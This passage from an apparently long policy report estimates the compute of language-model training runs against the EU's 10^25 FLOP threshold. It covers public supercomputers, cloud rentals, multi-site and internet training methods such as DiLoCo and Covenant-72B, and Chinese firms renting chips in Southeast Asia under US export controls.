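Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted the operations in each part of the model and arrived at 6.74 × 10^24, 7% more than the short formula gives. Their count includes operations the formula leaves out, such as comparing each token with the others in the same passage.

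For the estimate from hardware, the project gives about 6 million chip-hours, or 2.16 × 10^10 chip-seconds. This figure already combines the number of chips and the length of the run. The peak speed is 990 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, so the result depends on the utilisation:

| Basis of the estimate | Utilisation | FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | not needed | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
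| The project's own count | not needed | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67% |
| 6 million chip-hours | 30% | 6.4 × 10^24 | 64% |
| 6 million chip-hours | 40% | 8.6 × 10^24 | 86% |
| 6 million chip-hours | 50% | 1.07 × 10^25 | 107% |
| 4,096 chips for 90 days | 40% | 1.26 × 10^25 | 126% |

The project's reported speed gives a realistic value for utilisation. Each chip processed 723 tokens per second, and each token required about 6 × 70 × 10^9 operations, which comes to 3.0 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 31% of the peak. With this value, the two formulas agree to within a few per cent. The agreement shows that the published figures are consistent, but it isn't fully independent evidence because the utilisation itself comes from the design formula.

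The last row of the table uses the team's estimate that the run would take 90 days, including overheads, once the system was working properly. At 723 tokens per second per chip, 4,096 chips could process 15 trillion tokens in 59 days. The other 31 days allow for failures, restarts and similar delays. Average utilisation over the 90 days is therefore only about 20%.

Apertus stayed below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The same model would have reached it if trained on about 22 to 24 trillion tokens. An outsider who estimated the compute from only the number of chips and the dates, assuming 40% utilisation, would have wrongly placed Apertus above the threshold.

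Estimates based on chip-hours can be even less accurate for smaller projects. If Lucie processed 2.3 trillion tokens, the size given for its training corpus, the design formula gives about 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Running at full speed for the reported chip-hours, its chips would have performed 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so utilisation would be about 5%. The same comparison gives about 8% for the brain-image models on JUPITER. The projects may have counted chip-hours or operations differently, but estimating their training compute from chip-hours at 40% utilisation would overstate it several times.

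### A whole public machine for 90 days

The 16-bit speeds listed by Raffi and colleagues give two estimates of how much computation each machine could do if one developer had sole use of it for 90 days. The first assumes 40% utilisation, and the second assumes 20%, the average for Apertus including overheads.

| Machine | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at 20% | Days to 10^25 FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 7.2 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 12 |
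| Alps | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 27 |
| LUMI | 1.4 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^24 | 63 |
| Leonardo | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67 |

JUPITER and Alps could pass the European threshold even at the lower rate. None of the four machines could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, though JUPITER could get there in about 124 days at 40%. These figures assume that a single project uses the whole machine. With a tenth of JUPITER, a project could perform 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than Apertus needed.

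Company sites are much larger than public supercomputers. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites a November 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that the two biggest have a combined capacity of about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 90 times JUPITER's 23,500 or so. Companies are also buying much of the new hardware. Only 27 machines were new to the TOP500 in November, the fewest since the list began in 1993. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* attributes this to demand from AI data centres.

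### New public capacity

Governments are adding computing capacity for AI, but they usually divide it among many centres and projects. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch et al., 2026) reports that the European Union has established 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller AI Factory Antennas. The AI Factories offer supercomputing and support for AI projects. An applicant who wants to use several facilities has to deal with different hardware, separate queues and allocations that expire at different times.

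Lucie and Apertus were both trained on public supercomputers, so Palanciyan and colleagues' claim that the allocations public centres currently award are too small to train a language model is too sweeping. The claim is more plausible for models near the size of the leading commercial ones, because training one would take up most of a large public machine for months.

In the United States, the Department of Energy is expanding its computing capacity for the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump established by executive order in November 2025, partly to train AI models for science on federal data. Lux is the first of two supercomputers in a $1 billion agreement between the department and the chip maker AMD. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge has opened Lux to scientific users and expects to receive another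 large machine, Discovery, in 2028.

Lux offers 3.5 million server-hours a year. About half support the Genesis Mission and the rest are available to AMD, so a machine at a government laboratory can also serve a company. With eight chips per server, the Genesis Mission's half comes to about 14 million chip-hours a year, which would provide about 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. One project could pass 10^25 FLOP with about a fifth of that time, but the programme will have to share it among many projects.

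### Reserved clusters and scattered machines

A cloud customer needs a contract and enough money rather than a successful research application. The contract determines whether the rented chips can work together. In a reserved cluster, the provider sets aside a block of servers on a fast network for one customer. Customers can also rent servers one by one, which may be in different buildings or regions. The cheapest are often "spot" machines, spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice.

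Cloud companies can build clusters that match public supercomputers. Microsoft's Eagle, part of its Azure cloud, ranks seventh on the TOP500 with a score of 561 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Eagle uses H100s, and reaching that score takes at least 8,400 of them at their peak 64-bit speed. It connects them with NVIDIA's InfiniBand, a fast network technology that JUPITER and Leonardo also use. Other chip makers offer similar equipment. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes how the company Zyphra trained a mixture-of-experts model on AMD chips with AMD's own network.

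The same number of scattered chips would be much less useful. Suppose a developer rents 64 servers, each with eight H100s, to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Each server holds a full copy of the model and processes 65,536 tokens per step. The arithmetic takes about one second at 40% utilisation. To combine the gradients, each server then has to receive about two numbers per parameter, or 32 gigabytes at two bytes each.

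That transfer takes less than a tenth of a second in a reserved cluster where each chip has a 400-gigabit-per-second connection. It takes about 26 seconds if the servers are far apart and each has a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. With the same 512 chips, each step would take about 25 times as long on the scattered machines, unless the developer used a method that exchanges results less often.

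Palanciyan and colleagues cite measurements of training on spot machines across several continents, where data-transfer fees could exceed the price of the machines. They also cite a model of training across cloud regions in which data parallelism slowed sharply. Pipeline parallelism kept its speed but had higher transfer fees.

At $2 per chip-hour, the price that Clark assumed in 2024, renting 4,096 chips for 90 days would cost about $18 million. Customers who reserve a cluster normally pay for it even when training stops. If the run had the same overheads as the Apertus estimate, about $6 million would pay for time when training made no progress. Lucie's chip-hours would cost about $1.1 million at the same price. Actual prices depend on the chip, the length of the contract and demand.

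### Hybrid computing

Rented machines can join a developer's main training run or do other jobs for the project, but they increase the run's maximum size only if they join it. A developer with 1,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Another 1,000 chips on the same fast network would double that. If the rented chips only prepare data or test the model, the main run stays at 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, although the developer no longer has to interrupt it for those tasks.

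Rented chips are seldom in the same building as the customer's own, so they are better suited to separate jobs, which need little communication with the main cluster and can therefore run on slower or older machines. During the Apertus project, CSCS used older A100s to prepare data and evaluate the model while training ran on newer chips. For *MiniLingua* (2025), a small model for European languages, researchers had access to LUMI but did the data processing and fine-tuning on Triton, a machine at Aalto University in Finland.

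Moving the files is manageable if done only occasionally. The Apertus training data filled 63 terabytes, which would take about 14 hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The finished model's parameters would take about two minutes.

Reinforcement learning requires more communication between machines than separate jobs do, but less than a shared training run. Many copies of the model attempt tasks at the same time, and they can run on separate machines because they don't have to exchange gradients. Each copy still needs the new parameters from time to time, because attempts from an outdated model become less useful.

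Generating text requires only the forward pass, so a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, or about 2% of what Apertus needed for pretraining. If a law counts the compute used to generate training data, as the AI Act does, rented machines can add to a model's total without running any training steps.

### Federations of computing centres

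Computing centres can form a federation to share capacity. In the simplest arrangement, each job goes to whichever centre has room. The federation can then complete more jobs, but no single run can use more than one centre's machine.

Some researchers want to train one model across several centres. One approach is federated learning, in which each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only its changes to the model to a central program. *Placing the Control Plane* (2026) applies this approach to machines with job queues. It draws on three British systems, Isambard-AI and Isambard 3 in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge.

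Palanciyan and colleagues trained one language model on three supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. No central authority could reserve all three machines at once, so the researchers let each site join the run when its job reached the front of the queue and leave when the job ended. Training could continue with only one site, or pause if none was available.

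A central program assigned each site blocks of training data for a limited time. If a site disappeared, its assignment expired and other sites could take its blocks. Sites left the run four times in nearly 24 hours. The program reclaimed 25 of the 2,070 blocks it had assigned, and no block was lost or used twice. Frontier processed more than half of the data and Snellius about a tenth, so dividing the data equally in advance would have left Frontier idle while Snellius caught up.

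The resulting model was worse than one trained at a single site for the same number of steps, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 34.7 compared with 28.2. Training was also slower in a comparison with only two sites, taking almost 20 hours on LUMI and Snellius together but less than six on Snellius alone. The researchers call their method "operational rather than competitive". They tested only one small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the method would work near 10^25 FLOP.

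The benefit of a federation also depends on how long the job queues at each site. Palanciyan and colleagues calculated how long LUMI and Snellius would take to train the same model together on 100 billion tokens, assuming that neither site had to wait for the other's results. With no queues, the run would take 1.1 days. With a 40-hour queue at Snellius, it would take 2.3 days, and LUMI would do 61% of the work. If the 40-hour queue were at LUMI instead, Snellius would finish the whole run in 1.6 days, before LUMI could start.

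## One training run across several sites

Palanciyan and colleagues trained one small model on three supercomputers. AI companies have trained much larger models in several data centres at once, and start-ups have combined machines from many contributors over ordinary internet connections. In all these runs, the copies of the model have to stay nearly identical, which is difficult because the connections between sites are far slower than those inside a cluster.

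### Distributed and decentralised training

"Distributed training" used to mean any training on more than one chip, but every large model is now trained that way. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) therefore proposes narrower definitions. Distributed training is a single run that a central entity coordinates across physically distant groups of chips. In decentralised training, members of a community contribute the chips, and no central entity coordinates the run. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies "decentralized" to both.

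Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of distributed training. It fits the definition well because one company controlled the run and used several data centres. They add that Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way, though the distances between the sites are not public.

Gemini 2.5, a later model, is harder to classify. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google split its training across several nearby buildings. Epoch AI's definition of a data centre can cover a group of nearby buildings, so the run could count as either a distributed one or a very large one at a single site.

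Kryś and colleagues give INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters from the start-up Prime Intellect, as their example of decentralised training. It fits only half of their definition, because outside contributors supplied the machines but needed approval to take part. Kryś and colleagues write that most networks are still centrally controlled, either by a single server that combines the results or by an organisation that assigns work and manages the machines. In a fully decentralised run, the machines would coordinate directly and check one another's work. No training system had achieved that when they wrote, so in practice "decentralised" mostly refers to who supplies the chips.

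### Ordinary synchronisation over a distance

Distant sites can use ordinary data parallelism if the connection between them is fast enough for an exchange of gradients after every step. The time needed to send one set of gradients is

time = parameters × bits per number / connection speed

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 16 bits per number, that is 1.12 × 10^12 bits, or 140 gigabytes. The table gives the time for one transfer, with and without 146-fold compression. A full all-reduce can take about twice as long.

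| Connection speed | 140 gigabytes | After 146-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 11 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 1.9 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 3.1 hours | 77 seconds |

The compression ratio comes from Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet and described below. Its developers' settings produce that ratio only if the original numbers have 32 bits. With 16-bit numbers, the same method compresses the data by a factor of 73, and the 77 seconds become about two and a half minutes.

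Suppose a training step takes six seconds, about as long as Meta's cluster needed for the arithmetic in one step of Llama 3.1 405B. If sites connected at 100 gigabits per second exchanged uncompressed gradients after every step, their chips would be idle 65% of the time. Epoch AI calculates that ordinary training of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years over home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, because each of its 235,000 updates would take eight days.

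Distance also adds a delay that more bandwidth can't remove. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre of optical fibre, so 1,000 km adds about 5 milliseconds each way. This delay hardly matters for data parallelism when a training step lasts several seconds, but it makes tensor parallelism between distant sites impractical.

### Local SGD and DiLoCo

Sites can reduce the traffic by exchanging results less often. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method of training a model by adjusting its parameters after each batch. In local SGD, every site trains its own copy for many steps, and the sites then average the copies. The idea is decades old. Arthur Douillard and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2023 under the name DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". It works as follows:

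1. All sites start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for H steps. These are the inner steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones to find its total change.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. A second optimiser, the rule that turns changes into new parameters, applies the average to θ. This is the outer step, after which all sites continue from the same result.

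With M sites, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

where θ_m stands for the parameters at site m after its inner steps. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90 at one site and 0.96 at another. The changes are 0.10 and 0.04, with an average of 0.07, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.93. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, it will end up somewhat below 0.93. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, note that momentum produced much better models than simple averaging did.

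DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H. According to Epoch AI, H could be as high as 500 in the original experiments with only a small loss of quality. With six-second steps, 100 inner steps take ten minutes, so an 11-second transfer would add less than 2% to the time. At 100 megabits per second, sites would wait more than three hours for each transfer, even though 500 steps take 50 minutes. Sites with connections that slow need to compress the data as well.

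The copies diverge between exchanges, so their average may be worse than one model trained on all the data.

Charles and colleagues studied this loss of efficiency in their 2025 work on scaling laws for DiLoCo. Epoch AI interprets their results to mean that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. To match the quality of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in one cluster, a developer using eight sites would therefore need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need 1.5^4.4, or about six times, as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same quality. This is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates far beyond eight sites.

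### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but the sites still exchange the whole model at once, so their connections are unused for most of the run and overloaded during each exchange. To address this, Douillard and colleagues introduced Streaming DiLoCo in 2025, which divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times. The sites keep training while a fragment is being sent, and they send 4 bits per number instead of 16 or 32.

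Suppose the sites divide a model with 70 billion parameters into 24 equal fragments and send one at each six-second step. At 4 bits per number, a fragment is about 1.5 gigabytes, so sending it needs a connection of about 2 gigabits per second. Sending all the gradients at 16 bits in the same six seconds would need 187 gigabits per second. The reduction in bandwidth is 96-fold, close to the 100-fold that Epoch AI gives for Streaming DiLoCo.

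Training during the transfer is risky because the incoming update is based on an older version of the model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test of this approach in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, without splitting the model into fragments. When five training steps overlapped with the transfer, training broke down after about 900 steps under one group of settings and about 500 under another. Sending the model in fragments therefore seems to help keep training stable as well as spread out the traffic.

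### Decoupled DiLoCo

In both earlier versions, a slow or broken site can hold up all the others. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes this dependence. It divides the chips into groups called learners and adds a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors.

Each learner trains continuously and reports its progress to the syncer. At set times the syncer collects one fragment of the model from the learners that are ready. It can proceed with a single learner, but if time allows, it waits briefly for others. It gives each learner the weight

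weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

so a learner that has processed more text since the last update counts for more, particularly if it did so in fewer steps. The syncer then sends the new fragment to the learners, which replace their old one without stopping. A learner that breaks down misses some updates and, after a long failure, copies the current state from another learner.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested the method with simulated failures. They assumed that each chip would fail once a year on average, about six times as often as in Meta's Llama run. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would have a failure every 26 seconds on average. The table shows how much of the available chip time went into useful training.

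| Simulated chips | Ordinary training, fixed number of chips | Ordinary training that continues with fewer chips | Decoupled DiLoCo, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Google's public announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with 27%. Comparing it with 58% is fairer because large developers can already continue a run with fewer chips.

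Models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo were about as good as those from ordinary training. At 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, with failures simulated at the level of 1.2 million chips, the Decoupled DiLoCo model averaged 69.8% on text tests and the ordinary one 69.7%. The largest model in the comparison had 9 billion parameters, and the experiments actually ran on thousands of chips. Quality fell slightly in a smaller test with 16 learners.

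On a mix of two chip generations, the model averaged 37.6% on image tests when the syncer waited for all eight learners. When the syncer never waited, every chip stayed busy but the average fell to 25.7%. A short wait for slower learners raised it to 37.0% and still kept the chips busy.

Decoupled DiLoCo can also use chips that are available only part of the time. In one test, Google doubled the number of learners for half of the computation. The run took 25% less time, the largest saving possible in that arrangement. Ordinary data parallelism saved nothing, partly because adding chips to such a run takes time.

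Douillard reports that Google has also tried the method over real distances, training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second. At those speeds, one uncompressed 16-bit transfer of the model would take 38–96 seconds. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. One company supplied all the chips and the syncer, so this is distributed training as Kryś and colleagues define it.

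### INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 was an early test of DiLoCo over the public internet. Contributors trained the model on a trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, using up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. Each server worked alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged its changes at 8 bits per number. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exchange took 8.3 minutes on average, so the chips spent about 82% of the time computing.

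INTELLECT-1 was weak for its size. It scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, where guessing scores 25%. Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster, scored 41.7% with fewer parameters. But Llama 2 7B was trained on twice as many tokens with about 40% more compute, so the comparison is weak evidence about DiLoCo itself. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute.

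### Covenant-72B

The start-up Covenant AI trained a much larger model, Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × P × D, the run took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. That is about 5% of the European threshold and a fourteenth of what Apertus used. About 155 H100s in one building could do the same computation in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

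In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues called it the largest collaborative training run over the internet. The claim doesn't cover companies that link their own data centres. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (June 2026), Toth and Oprisa report running a slightly larger model, with 75.8 billion parameters, across three machines to produce text, but they trained only small models.

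Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run without approval, but participants were expected to have at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, the generation after the H100. This excluded ordinary home computers. At least 70 participants contributed at some point. On average, 24.4 were active in each round. The number whose work was accepted averaged 16.9 per round, with a maximum of 20. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared public record that no single operator keeps).

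Because anyone could participate, the developers had to guard against faulty or dishonest work. In each round, a validating program applied some participants' changes to the model and measured whether its prediction error fell, both on the text assigned to each participant and on other text. If the error fell more on the other text, the participant had probably copied someone else's work or ignored the assignment, so the program gave a negative score. The system also scaled all contributions to a typical size so that no single participant could dominate the average.

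Each round consisted of 30 inner steps over 20 minutes, followed by an exchange. To compress the changes, the training program divided them into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072 at 32 bits per number, which accounts for the 146-fold compression. The program kept what it had left out and added 95% of it to the next round's changes.

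Carrying over the remainder may explain why such coarse numbers worked. In Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, reducing the precision of the changes from 16 bits to 4 raised prediction error by 0.09%, but reducing it to 2 bits raised the error by 32%.

The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the participants spent about 94.5% of the time computing. Lidin and colleagues call this share "compute utilization", but it doesn't measure how much of the chips' peak speed the run used. The published settings imply about 5.4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip. Meta's engineers got 4 × 10^14 from the older, slower H100.

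The 70 seconds are also hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues assume, 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At 896 bits per block, each participant's changes take up about 2 gigabytes. Uploading them would take 145 seconds, and downloading the changes from 19 other participants would take about ten minutes. The real connections may have been faster or the files smaller, so the 94.5% is not a reliable estimate of what participants could achieve at the assumed speeds.

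The model's quality is more encouraging. The table compares it with two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short description, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Where trained | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
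| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as K2 with slightly less compute, but the comparison isn't controlled because the models were trained on different data. Covenant-72B scored only 62.5% on MMLU, below K2, until a final training phase on about 14 billion tokens of carefully selected text. The results show that slow connections did not ruin the model, but not how much better it would have been if trained on the same data in one cluster.

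Participants didn't need permission to contribute, but Covenant AI still controlled several decisions about the run. When fewer participants joined than expected, the developers changed the training schedule to allow a longer run. When progress slowed near the end, they reduced the size of the outer steps. They also chose the data and had participants exchange files through storage from one company, Cloudflare.

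### Smaller machines and reinforcement learning

Each DiLoCo site needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model. To include smaller machines, developers can split the model between them. The start-up Pluralis Research does this with pipeline parallelism, and compresses the results sent between machines by up to 100-fold. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. The method becomes more practical as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between machines but quadruples the computation.

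Toth and Oprisa propose giving each block of layers its own training goal, so that a machine could train one block without waiting for error signals from the rest of the model. On a small language task, their method came close to ordinary training, with a prediction error of 1.36 compared with 1.32. In a simulated long-distance network, it matched synchronised training when 86% of the updates arrived before the deadline, but did clearly worse when only 22% did.

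Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better because it needs less communication. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect combined more than 800 servers to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The servers generating attempts worked with slightly outdated parameters and used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

It is uncertain whether the training improved INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, though the cause may be reinforcement learning generally rather than the distance between machines. Prime Intellect trained the next model in the series, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

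### Company runs over several sites

Companies have more money for fast connections than volunteer networks do, but they publish little about how they use those connections. The table separates completed runs from tests and plans.

| Company and project | Sites | Distance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | Several data centres | Unpublished | Completed run |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Several data centres | Unpublished | Completed run |
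| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several buildings | Nearby | Completed run |
| Google, model with 12 billion parameters | Four US regions | Unpublished | Completed experiment |
| NVIDIA, model with 340 billion parameters | Two data centres | 1,000 km | Test |
| Microsoft, Azure network | Several regions | Long distances | Plan |

Epoch AI quotes Microsoft's plan for a network "to enable large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". In the Transformer news article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis says that Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies. He takes this as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI know how to train across several data centres.

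A fast network makes such training possible, but companies also need one to move data and to serve customers from several places. The contracts and the stated aim don't show how often Microsoft or OpenAI trains one model across distant sites, or how much efficiency they lose by doing so.

### A 10-gigawatt run on paper

Epoch AI has worked out what a distributed training run using 10 gigawatts of electricity would require. That is about ten times as much as the largest current site in the earlier table supplies to its computing hardware. Few places could supply that much, so the plan places data centres near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300–800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fibre network would connect them.

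The cluster would have about 3.7 million chips and could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI imagines a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. The plan uses ordinary data parallelism between the sites, with an exchange after every step. Whether it works depends on the time available for that exchange:

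1. With 1.1 billion tokens per step, the run needs about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can take about 4.8 seconds.
2. Epoch AI allows the exchange to add at most 5%, or about a quarter of a second.
3. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km.
4. At 16 bits per number, the gradients come to about 1.15 × 10^15 bits. A connection of 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) per second could send them in 0.19 seconds.

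The total is about 0.22 seconds, just within the limit. A connection of that speed would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres. Servers would cost another $150 billion.

The calculation assumes that the very large batch remains useful. It extrapolates from research on much smaller training runs, in which the useful batch size grew roughly with the square root of the amount of data. If developers had to use smaller batches, each step would be shorter and the exchange would take a larger share of the time. They could compensate with faster connections, up to the limit set by the speed of light in the fibre. A method such as DiLoCo would need much less bandwidth but might reduce quality.

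Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get the power. Links between sites add points of failure, and every site needs its own permits, builders and staff. A single cluster also remains useful if a future training method needs more communication. The advantage of several sites is that each needs a smaller grid connection, which utilities can usually provide sooner.

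### How far internet training could grow

Opinions differ on whether the public internet could support the largest runs. In Transformer's article, Ege Erdil, whose work on data movement set out the limits inside a cluster, says that training a leading model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible. Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that a run at that scale is probably feasible. It estimated that sending fewer and smaller numbers would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1 to be trained with 64 times as much compute. Covenant-72B has since reached seven times INTELLECT-1's size, but with only eight times its compute. Nobody has tried all the techniques together on a much larger run.

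Finding enough chips is the bigger problem. Epoch AI calculates that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet grew about 20-fold a year after 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. The internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller, and at those rates would take about five and a half years to catch up.

To judge how long such growth could last, Epoch AI looks at two other networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Over 100 days, that would amount to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP if every machine worked at full speed, or about 8 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Kryś and colleagues warn that speeds in protein simulation don't translate directly to AI training.

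The Bitcoin network is a more generous comparison. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion. That much money would pay for a one-gigawatt AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From the two cases, Epoch AI infers that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but considers them unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade.

Some later evidence points to slower growth. Epoch AI estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but the settings Lidin and colleagues later published imply only about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s with 20 participants. Meta's Prometheus site could provide nearly 4,000 times that at 40% utilisation. Growth from INTELLECT-1, whose technical report appeared in December 2024, to Covenant-72B in March 2026 was also only about fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at that rate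 internet training would not be catching up.

A training run over the internet could exceed a legal threshold without matching the leading models. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 21 times as much compute as Covenant-72B used. If efficiency stayed the same, roughly 350 participants with eight B200s each could supply that in another three-month run. Internet training would reach that level in early 2027 if its compute grew 20-fold a year, or in early 2028 if it grew fivefold a year.

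## Four meanings of location-independent training

The chips in an internet training run may be in a dozen countries, and the person who started the run may be in none of them. "Location-independent training" is a convenient name for this, but the phrase can mean any of four things:

- The developer need not be near the chips.
- The chips could stand in many different places.
- One run need not stay at one site.
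- The law that applies doesn't depend on where the chips are.

Each claim needs its own evidence. If a company in Beijing rents a cluster in Malaysia, that proves a developer can work remotely, but not that the same training run could have used half its chips in Indonesia or that Malaysian law doesn't apply to the run.

### Developers far from their chips

Engineers routinely send programs and training data to a cluster over the network and receive the finished parameters the same way, so only the maintenance staff have to be in the building. Remote use has also had a legal advantage for Chinese companies, because US export controls stop them from buying Nvidia's best chips but for several years appeared to let them rent the same chips abroad.

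In October 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred sellers from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to the National Law Review, the wording left unclear whether the ban covered renting out the chips' computing time. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and companies built data centres there to serve customers in China.

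*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, cites two people with direct knowledge who said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. They said offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The Chinese companies typically leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran.

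Some of these rentals were small. In one case, Asia Times reports, the customers rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre, apparently without breaking any law. If each server held eight H100s, the servers could have performed about 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, slightly more than it took to train Apertus.

ByteDance's later plans were much larger. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* relays a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026 about a $2.5 billion cluster in Malaysia. It was to have 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200s, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. The cloud company Aolani would own and operate the machines. At 40% utilisation, the full cluster would perform 10^25 FLOP in less than four days and 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days.

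The evidence for this deal is fairly good. Nvidia commented on it publicly and called such use legal, and ByteDance had already been renting H100s from Aolani since February 2025. But the 36,000 chips were only planned. In September, Aolani (2026) announced another 22,000 chips for early 2027, which would bring its total to just over 48,000. That leaves about 26,000 without the new chips, so Aolani does not seem to have completed the ByteDance cluster by September.

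Chinese law bars the country's technology companies from taking private data abroad, according to the Irish Times article, so a developer that adapts a model to a Chinese client's confidential records has to do that training in China. The developer can still be hundreds of kilometres from the chips, provided both are in China.

### The Kimi K3 case

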